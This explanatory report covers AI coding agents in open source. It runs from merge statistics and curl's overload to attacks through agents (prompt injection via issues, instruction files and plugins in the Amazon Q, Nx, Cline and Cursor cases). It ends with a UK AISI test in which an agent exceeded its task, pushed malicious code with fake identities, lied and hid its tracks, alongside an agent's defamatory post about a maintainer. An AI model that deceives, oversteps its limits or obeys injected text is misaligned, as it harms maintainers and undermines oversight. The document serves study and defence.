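Pull requests that openly came from an agent did even worse. Projects merged them 8.4 percentage points less often than human ones, even for the same type of change in the same repository. The code may have been worse, or reviewers may have distrusted the label. Agent pull requests were also about four times larger than human ones, so reviewers had more to read.

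Refusal rates vary a lot with the type of work. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study of bug fixes in the AIDev dataset in which projects refused 46.41% of the agents' proposals. The reasons are often unclear. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 refusals and attributed 35.7% to technical failures and 31.2% to process issues, such as duplicates, but couldn't explain the rest. In the sample used by *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of refused pull requests had no clear feedback, which saves maintainers time but gives honest contributors nothing to learn from.

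Agents' changes can be merged very quickly. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covers agents' attempts to make software run faster, the median accepted change took 1.2 hours and the median refused one about a day. This speed doesn't show that agents save reviewers time. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent pull requests come through the account of a developer who often works on the project, so the person merging the change may have asked the agent for it. When people discuss AI-written code, they go through 11.8% more rounds of comments than for human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026).

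Some agent code may save maintainers work later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects later undid 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human ones. Agent code in general was also less likely to contain warning signs such as passwords written into the code. The data end in July 2025, so they describe older agents.

### Unwanted pull requests from strangers

Maintainers call low-value AI-generated submissions "slop". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled this way and found 1,786, of which 11 were merged. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then levelled off. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours.

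Only 76 of the 10,000 projects used such labels, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and a Python tool called Click, account for about 42% of the cases. The true number of cases is certainly higher, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. But some of the rise may only be due to the word "slop" becoming fashionable.

Two-thirds of these pull requests referred to an existing issue, so most tried to address something already on the project's list. Maintainers often objected that the author had broken the project's AI policy (141 cases) or that the changes made no sense (122). In 117 cases, the only objection was that the work looked AI-generated. Maintainers suspected malicious code in three cases.

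*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares AI submissions to an attack that floods a server with traffic until it fails. The paper uses data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast how many pull requests 294 popular projects would get in 2025. The actual number was 6.8% higher than forecast, or about 520 extra pull requests a week. That is fewer than two per project, which is too few to fit the comparison. About 497 of the 520 came from people who contributed to the project more than once, so one-time contributors accounted for only a small part of the increase.

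Projects merged pull requests from one-time contributors 18% less often than forecast, so either these contributors' work got worse or maintainers got stricter. The study has no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 may have contributed. It also ends before the rise that Raskin and colleagues found in 2026.

Averages also hide the projects that are struggling. Afroz and colleagues quote emails between mentors of newcomers to open source. One mentor wrote that several Python groups were taking the year off because of burnout. Another used to enjoy reviewing beginners' mistakes because the beginners were genuinely trying to learn, but now felt that reviewing was "free work for robots".

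For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents were generally willing to review AI-written changes that had a limited scope and evidence of testing, if a person answered questions and took responsibility afterwards.

### curl's two floods

The best-documented case of overload is curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. He writes in *The pressure* that he has worked on it full-time since 2019, usually about 50 hours a week.

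In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. The share of reports that were correct used to be above 15%, but it fell below 5% in 2025. Many reports described problems that an AI had made up, and some took a long time to disprove.

Stenberg tried several remedies. According to LWN, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted bad reports, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node.js, hadn't seen a similar rise.

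By spring, curl had almost stopped getting worthless reports, but many good ones had replaced them. By May, it was getting more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. For each real vulnerability, the team has to confirm the problem, write a fix, find when the mistake entered the code and publish an advisory. Stenberg wrote that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his working hours.

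The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and the posts before it, Stenberg (2026) says they felt relieved within days and finally had time to review other people's pull requests and work on neglected code. He calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

It didn't solve the problem. The 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious. Later that month, curl began asking people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers could help. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but Stenberg accepted that because the main maintainers were "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink".

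In early November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were real but minor, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Some of the other proposed fixes were almost right, but a person usually had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when he wrote.

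By late November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. AI tools didn't create these flaws, and finding them has made curl's users safer. But the good reports are harder on the maintainers than the bad ones were, because ignoring them would leave users exposed. The load may fall once the tools have found the old flaws, although in October Stenberg expected no decrease for several months.

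### Projects limit who can contribute

GitHub has gradually given projects more ways to restrict outside contributions. In February, it began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators, as its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes. In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open in one project at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. By the end of that month, projects could also stop outsiders from opening issues, as Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports.

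Maintainers of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, and AutoGPT, an AI agent project, told GitHub that the cap helps. GitHub chose which comments to publish, but maintainers probably do prefer getting one pull request from a stranger rather than ten.

GitHub acknowledges that the cap does not stop someone from spreading pull requests over many projects. It would barely have affected Kai Gritun, the agent account that approached dozens of projects within days. GitHub also plans to let contributors exceed the cap automatically if they have, for example, an older account or a previously merged pull request in the project.

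*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that some projects close pull requests automatically, require approval in advance or no longer accept pull requests at all. Such restrictions are still unusual. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects in which 118 had an AI policy, and 78% of those policies allowed AI help.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

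Refusing a pull request usually causes a maintainer little trouble, but it caused Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer Matplotlib maintainer, much more in February 2026, when he turned down an agent's speed improvement.

Willison notes that Matplotlib had labelled the task a "good first issue", and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that only humans were allowed to take it on. Projects set such tasks aside to help newcomers learn, so even a correct patch from an agent would have defeated much of the purpose.

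The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post saying that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accusing him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh called it a "hit piece" and wrote that it used the language of oppression. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the news site Ars Technica withdrew its article on the case because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

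The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open source by itself. The agent had its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched it between several AI models. The operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh.

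That account comes from someone with an obvious reason to blame the agent. The AI Incident Database, which has a record of Shambaugh's follow-up post on the operator, says only that the agent "allegedly" published the attack. 404 Media also warns that people often exaggerate how independent such agents are, citing Moltbook, a social network for agents where much of the activity clearly came from humans.

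Whoever wrote the post, an agent can produce this kind of pressure with little human effort. The probable sockpuppets who harassed Lasse Collin, the xz maintainer, sent only a handful of emails. There is no sign that MJ Rathbun's operator wanted control of Matplotlib, and Shambaugh stood his ground publicly with a team behind him. A lone maintainer in poor health might give in more easily.

### Where agents save work

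Agents could also take over some of the reviewing. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after 30.6% fewer rounds than those started by a person. This might mean that the AI's comments were easy to deal with, or that people ignored them. Farrag cites research in which AI comments led to changes less often than human ones, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Rahman and colleagues cite a clearer saving at Google, where developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. This saving is useful but small compared with the growth in pull requests.

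Software can also help maintainers sort the queue. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained models on the information available when a pull request opened. The models were good at predicting whether a project would accept it, but much worse at predicting how long that would take or how many comments it would get. A maintainer could use them to find pull requests that are likely to be accepted, but not those that will take a long time to review. The clarity of the text was also among the strongest predictors, which an attacker's agent could exploit by writing a clear description.

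Agents also write tests and backport fixes (adapt them for older versions that people still use), but there is much less data on how much time this saves. At curl, AI has made it easier to produce a working demonstration of a problem, and reports now often include one. Engineers at Aisle, a company that searches code with AI, have also written several dozen commits for curl themselves, and Stenberg has only praise for them.

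Aisle's approach is probably the best model, because it provides people as well as findings. Other help has mostly been more AI. Tsai notes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* that Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as part of its security programme, Project Glasswing. This helps a project that wants to find bugs, but curl already had more than it could handle.

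Stenberg wants companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers. During the July break, only paying customers could get help with vulnerabilities. This gave worried companies a good reason to sign up, but none did.

### Could overload lead to another xz?

In some ways, agents are recreating the situation that Jia Tan, the xz attacker, exploited. An overloaded maintainer has good reason to welcome a stranger who does careful work and asks for nothing. Limits on outsiders may make this worse, because they make a place on the list of trusted people more valuable. One developer quoted by Afroz and colleagues already worries that people are building realistic GitHub profiles for supply-chain attacks, though this is a suspicion, not a documented case.

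But overload can also make projects more cautious. curl's maintainers took a month off and changed their rules instead of handing the project to somebody new. They are a team, with some members paid to work full-time, while Collin was alone. His trouble was mostly poor health and a lack of time, not a flood of submissions. An agent that handled routine patches might have helped him, and it wouldn't have needed the right to publish releases. Agents could therefore make a small project safer if the maintainer controls them.

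The existing studies can't settle whether agents lighten or add to maintainers' work because their samples favor popular projects. Raskin and colleagues chose popular, mature repositories, and Afroz and colleagues required at least 5,000 stars, GitHub's version of a "like". Few people had heard of xz before the attack, so a library like it could easily be missing from both samples.

A better study would follow small packages that much other software depends on, and record who gets the right to merge code or publish releases. If overload is recreating the xz situation, newcomers should be getting these rights sooner than they did before 2025, especially in projects where unanswered reports have piled up. More of the new maintainers should also be people who aren't known from anywhere else. If overloaded projects are instead promoting fewer people, or promoting them more slowly, then overload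 is mainly keeping newcomers out, which would make Jia Tan's approach harder but leave tired maintainers with even less help.

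## How have coding agents been turned against the people who run them?

An overloaded maintainer can hand routine work, such as sorting bug reports, to an agent. The agent then reads whatever strangers write in those reports, so they can try to influence it.

### Why an agent makes a good target

An ordinary program that sorts bug reports treats the words "delete all files" in a report as data. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. Vyskočil and colleagues write that no current training method can guarantee that a model obeys its instructions.

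A hijacked coding agent can do far more harm than a hijacked chatbot because it can run commands with its user's permissions, often without asking first. Vyskočil and colleagues list the abilities that make agents useful, such as looking up missing information and installing missing software, and label each a "benefit/risk" because it can also harm the user.

The danger comes from giving an agent wide permissions and also letting it read strangers' text. An agent that reads such text but can't run anything might mislead its user but can't steal a password, and one that reads only its owner's files is hard to hijack even if its permissions are wide.

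### Where outsiders get in

Anyone with a free account can open an issue or a pull request on most public projects, so an agent that reads them may read text from strangers.

Attackers can also use instruction files. Many projects keep a file that explains to agents how to build and test the code, and agents follow it by design. Anyone who can change the file can therefore direct the agents of people who work on the project. A malicious instruction file doesn't have to be in a project. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes one found in a Downloads folder, with instructions meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. The company Forever Security published that case in October 2026.

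Configuration files can have the same effect. In June 2026, Amazon Web Services disclosed that a project's configuration files could run commands through the software behind its coding assistant, Amazon Q (*CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, 2026). The user first had to confirm that they trusted the project, but this is weak protection because people usually open a project when they have already decided to work on it.

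Agents also load other people's add-ons. An extension can put an agent into a code editor, and a plugin or "skill" (a bundle of instructions and scripts for a kind of task) gives the agent new abilities. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites a study by the security company Snyk in which about 13.4% of skills had at least one critical problem. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed only 157 as malicious, or under 0.2%. Snyk's figure is much higher partly because it includes accidents, such as passwords left in the files, so careless authors seem to be far more common than malicious ones.

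Finally, an agent may choose the wrong package. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and publish malicious code for the agent to install.

### Amazon Q and Nx: malware that called on agents

On 13 July 2025, an outsider added malicious code to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code. The extension had nearly one million installs, and the code was meant to wipe data, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. The attacker used an overly permissive access token from the extension's build configuration, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Amazon's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

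The attacker compromised the agent's distribution and also meant to use the agent itself. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a database of known vulnerabilities, describes the injected code as designed to call Amazon Q on the user's machine. A syntax error stopped the code from working, and AWS found that it had changed nothing in customers' systems. Amazon revoked the token, withdrew the version and released a clean one. The malicious code had already reached users by then, so the syntax error protected them more than Amazon's checks did.

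Six weeks later, other attackers did get agents to run. On 26 August 2025, they published malicious versions of several packages from Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installs a week. The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. Strumpflohner (2025), writing for the Nx team in *S1ngularity*, explains that an automated check had treated part of a stranger's pull request as a command, which eventually let the attackers steal the team's publishing token without hijacking an agent.

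The malware took passwords and keys from each machine and published them on GitHub. It also looked for installed copies of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and told them to search for more files worth stealing. The agents were only part of the attack, since the attackers got onto the machines by other means.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets published. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the published secrets.

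But the agents added little to this. About half the victims had at least one of the three tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and in many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder. The agents' searches succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 or so stolen files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. The malware's ordinary code had already collected most of what the attackers got. The agents used mid-2025 models, and today's would probably search better if they didn't refuse.

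The Nx team recognised the malicious packages because they had no provenance, which meant they hadn't come from the official build. npm let people install them anyway. The team has since switched to trusted publishing, and a person now has to approve each release with a second login factor.

### Cline: a hijacked agent and a stolen publishing token

The clearest public example of an attack through an agent happened to the team behind Cline, an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, the team set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to read and answer new GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this combination "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the project's machine.

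The agent had limited permissions and could read the code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the process that built Cline's nightly releases, and that process had access to the publishing credentials. An outsider who hijacked the agent could use the shared storage to get at the credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a personal agent program.

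That version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to The Hacker News (2026). The confirmed harm was low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start it, but the attacker could just as easily have sent those users a backdoor.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's demonstration before he meant to publish it and hijacked the issue-reading agent to steal the credentials. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

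Cline decided not to bring back the issue-reading agent. It stopped using shared storage in any process that handles publishing credentials and moved to trusted publishing. It also compared every npm release from the previous two months with the source code and found nothing else wrong. The same kind of check could have exposed the xz backdoor.

A case with much worse results became public in September 2026. According to Trent, the security company Mandiant reported that an attacker had taken over an active session with a coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a malicious package, which stole source code and GitHub tokens once somebody installed it. The attacker then released a worm that spread to about 100 internal repositories and poisoned one of the company's own packages. This was also an attack through an agent, but it is unclear from Trent's account whether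 the attacker used prompt injection or stole a login.

### The altered Claude Code extension

The attack on Cursor's marketplace on 29 October 2026 affected only how an agent was distributed. For about 11 hours, people who got Anthropic's Claude Code extension from the marketplace in the Cursor editor could receive an altered copy. Cursor's *Security notice* reports at most 5,000 affected users. Anthropic's own channels weren't affected.

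*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) points out that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and the person using it. The malicious code could therefore start as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without Claude doing anything.

The code tried to set up lasting remote access to each computer. Cursor says this failed on most machines because the code had errors and lacked administrator rights. The code still sent the attackers details about the machine and added a key that they might have used to log in later, so affected users had to clean up. Cursor rebuilt the marketplace, replaced its own keys and worked with a hosting company to take the attackers' server offline.

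Agents played a part in how the attackers got in. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the intrusion to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that helped it train and run models. The key gave access to a store of old coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of them still contained credentials, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). The attackers used these credentials to get into more of Cursor's systems. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that they used another stolen credential to replace the extension.

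Fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users had sessions exposed. Agents' sessions can contain credentials, so companies that keep sessions should remove the credentials before storing them and delete sessions they no longer need.

### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces for agent plugins often pin a plugin to one exact version that somebody has reviewed. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell, which made pinning unreliable in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Trent explains that these agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that they had received it. A plugin's owner could have supplied different code, and the agent would have reported a normal installation.

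Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could have turned malicious months after a user installed it, without any further action from them.

AIR built working demonstrations of the flaw and reported it in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot when AIR went public, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Trent doesn't mention any real attack that used the flaw.

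Plugin4Shell, like the npm flaw that Bloom Security disclosed a month later, was a gap in an ordinary check that users had good reason to rely on. Exploiting it didn't require fooling a model.

### Do agents check what they install?

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to install six research programs. Shan registered the full plan before running any trials, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Each program came in nine versions. One was an unmodified copy, and most of the others added something an agent could check, such as a signature, a build attestation or an SBOM. Two had a signature or attestation from the wrong party, as a hijacked release might.

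In just nine of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the agent opened one of these records before deciding whether to install. The agents never ran a command to verify a record, so they could not have noticed that the signatures were wrong. All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three models tested, which had 360 of the trials.

More capable models didn't do better in a smaller set of extra trials. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 attempts, each costing about ten times as much as an attempt with Sonnet, and GPT-5.6 opened nothing in 72.

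In half of the main trials, the agent had to ask permission before each command. This made no clear difference, but a script granted every request, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a person sometimes refused.

The result is a bit less alarming than it sounds, because the agents had no internet access and the signatures came in the same folder as the software and the list of keys for checking them. Anyone who tampered with the folder could have replaced all three, so a successful check wouldn't have proved much. Shan also didn't test any people, and a busy researcher might well have skipped the check too. Still, the agents almost never looked at the records, so they didn't skip the check because they had examined the records and found them useless.

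Shan also cites a study by Bagmar and Saraf, who tested seven models in four agent programs against 12 kinds of attack during installation. Both the model and the program around it affected whether an agent detected an attack. No combination of the two detected package versions with known vulnerabilities.

### How often are agents' settings too loose?

If agents rarely check for themselves, their settings matter more. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned the agent settings in 3,171 public GitHub repositories, of which 2,660 were assembled setups and 511 were collections of skills. They found at least one security exposure in 409 of the assembled setups, or 15.4%.

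The most common exposure, in 260 setups, was a tool server (a program that gives an agent extra tools) listed in the settings without a version. The agent might then run whatever the server's publisher releases next. In 101 setups, a skill could use a broad range of tools without asking, and in 67 the agent had wide permission to run commands. Some setups had more than one of these problems.

Kapner and colleagues found exposures but didn't measure what happened when the agents ran, so their findings don't show that attacks took place. Some users may also have granted wide permissions on purpose, inside a sealed environment where those permissions do little harm. The sample favours repositories that advertise their agent tools, so the share could be different elsewhere. Permission rules are also easy to misread. The scanner and the separate program that checked its findings both interpreted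 one of Claude Code's rules incorrectly, and correcting this removed 62 findings.

Naming an exact version would fix the most common problem, but then users have to install security fixes deliberately. It also works only if the software checks that it received the right version, which the agents affected by Plugin4Shell didn't do for plugins.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defences are also the easiest to defeat. A user can tell an agent not to do something, but Vyskočil and colleagues have seen agents break such an instruction, apologise and break it again. Blocking certain commands doesn't work reliably either, because agents find other ways to get the same result. A second AI can watch the first, but the same text may trick both. These measures are worth having because they will stop some accidents, but a project shouldn't rely on them alone to keep strangers away from its publishing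 token.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. It would have helped with ordinary automation too. Amazon's token could do more than it should have, and Nx's repository still had broad default permissions that GitHub had replaced in 2023 only for new repositories. The main drawback is the time it takes, because someone has to work out what each task needs, and an agent with too little access will get stuck. Cline's team had limited its agent's permissions and still missed an indirect route to the credentials.

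Isolation limits what an agent can reach in case it misbehaves. Vyskočil and colleagues let the agent work freely inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the user's computer, which keeps most of the speed that makes agents useful. They also argue that an agent shouldn't have direct access to the key it uses to reach its AI provider, because a hijacked agent could give the key away. Attackers tried to steal such keys in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models.

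A container takes effort to set up, and the agent may lack files it needs. The container also doesn't make the agent's code safe. If an outsider hijacks the agent, the agent can still put a backdoor in the code it writes there, and the user can then merge that code. Vyskočil and colleagues treat everything the agent produces as untrusted and agree with earlier research that people have to review it. Their design also assumes that the agent can't break out of the container.

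A project can also keep agents that read strangers' text away from anything that can publish. Cline plans to limit any future automation of this kind to reading, with no ability to run commands. This separation is probably the most useful rule for a small project because it doesn't depend on spotting a malicious message. But an agent that can't run anything can't test whether a reported bug is real, and builds may be slower without shared storage. The separation also has to cover indirect routes. If the reading agent writes a summary and a more powerful agent acts on it, a hidden instruction could pass from one to the other.

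Human approval works best when it is limited to a few important actions. AWS (2025) addressed some prompt-injection flaws in Amazon Q by making the agent ask before it ran certain commands. But in the trials where Shan required approval, agents made almost five requests per installation, which is enough to tire most people. Nx requires a person to approve each release, which is much less of a burden. That rule wouldn't protect the files on a developer's laptop, though, and the person approving a release may not know that it contains a backdoor.

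Shan recommends building verification into the program that runs the agent, so that it happens even when the model doesn't initiate it. But many projects have nothing to verify. In an earlier check of 30 research projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with an SBOM. A program that required these records would block almost every installation, and users would turn it off. Attackers have also released malicious packages with valid provenance, which would pass. A more practical start would be to stop an installation when a package that normally has provenance suddenly lacks it, which would have caught the malicious Nx packages.

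In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in allied countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance for organisations that want to use agents. OWASP, a non-profit security group, includes supply-chain failures in its list of the ten main risks for agentic AI systems. Such advice can help a security team argue for tighter permissions, but volunteer-run projects may have nobody to implement it. Cline took more than five weeks to act on a specific warning about its own agent.

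## Have agents themselves tried to put malicious code into other people's projects?

At least one has. In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and used false identities to argue for it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had asked the agent to solve a security puzzle. Nobody had hijacked the agent or told it to attack the project.

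### A security test with open internet access

The puzzle was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a player breaks into a practice network and retrieves a protected piece of data. UK AISI was comparing an existing practice network with a new one, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

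The institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that AI companies use to block dangerous hacking. Testers often work this way to see the most a model can do. Because the agents already had internet access, they didn't break out of a sealed environment. The public can't get these models without the filters, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

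On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour, then searched the records. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. Most of the 19 were part of one agent's long effort, so there were far fewer than 19 separate attacks.

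### The malicious pull request

That agent first tried permitted methods, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When these failed, it concluded that the target network got software from GitHub and looked for related projects. It chose one belonging to a developer who had nothing to do with the test. The agent opened a pull request containing malicious code, emailed the developer to ask for approval, and used other false identities to vouch for the change.

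A bystander became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to fix it, while trying to add the malicious code again. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. The agent kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process in one run.

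The agent also tried to use prompt injection on the AI coding tools of the people it contacted. Anthropic later examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions and found that in five of them, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. Elsewhere in these runs, Mythos 5 published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. XenoSpectrum reports no confirmed break-in from any of these actions.

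One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used them, so stopping one run might not end an attack.

### Why it happened

UK AISI thinks the agent was simply trying to complete its task and kept looking for another way in. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it harder by forbidding the use of a network that the intended solution needed. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with this mistake. But the mistake can't explain everything, because some agents went beyond the task even with the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

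The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought that models with safety training needed the instruction. It accepts that its choices partly enabled the incident, which is fair, although a human security tester would hardly need to be told to leave a stranger's project alone.

Afterwards, the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to iTnews, scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

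### How close was this to the xz attack?

Both attackers disguised malicious code as an ordinary contribution and used false identities to make one party look like several, although the extra accounts in the xz case were only probably fake. Both also had an innocent explanation ready. Jia Tan, for example, gave a harmless reason for replacing the hidden files in xz.

The UK AISI incident differed from the xz attack most in how long it took. Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years before planting the backdoor, while the AISI incident lasted from 25 to 28 July. The maintainer in the AISI incident only had to distrust a newcomer's pull request, whereas Lasse Collin would have had to distrust the person who had been helping him run xz.

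The pressure also had a different goal. The emails to Collin were meant to get him to share control of xz, while the agent only wanted approval for one change. It didn't need a maintainer's role, because it was trying to solve a puzzle and mistook the project for a way into the practice network. A successful attack would therefore have harmed a stranger without helping the agent finish its task. Jia Tan's aim is unknown, but the xz backdoor would have given its owner access to a huge number of servers.

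In both cases, someone outside the project noticed the attack. The bystander examined the agent's code before anyone merged it, while Andres Freund found the xz backdoor more than a month after its first release. The agent's haste probably made its attack easier to catch, because a pull request from an unknown account attracts more suspicion than one from a co-maintainer. But the institute warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". Only one careful person stopped the agent's change, and a maintainer with a long queue might have merged it before the warning came.

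### Replaying the attack with more evidence

During the attack, the agent referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI team tested whether the agent attacked them because it believed they were characters.

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software running the model periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They corrected words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added as many as 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued the task for up to 50 turns.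 Another AI simulated the results of Mythos 5's commands, so nothing reached the internet. In separate trials, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked anyway. In all 25 runs with the full 16 edits, it prepared or attempted an attack, though not all of these runs got as far as a harmful act.

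They then added a section to the summary that ruled the accounts out of scope and told the model not to attack them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The ban worked much better than evidence alone, but that failure rate is very high for a rule against attacking strangers. The test was slightly unnatural because the summary contradicted itself and because such limits normally come in the user's or developer's instructions, where the model might have given the ban more weight.

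Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six of them often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The six were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

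Projects can't rely on interviews to vet an agent. An agent may correctly answer that planting malicious code in a stranger's project is wrong, then do it several hours into a difficult task.

### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 did something similar to motivated reasoning, in which people accept bad arguments for a conclusion that suits them. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and counted how often each came up.

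In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's instruction file for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise, but many human developers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a proper exercise would never let players attack one. That argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise, which the model was supposed to work out. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the actual year.

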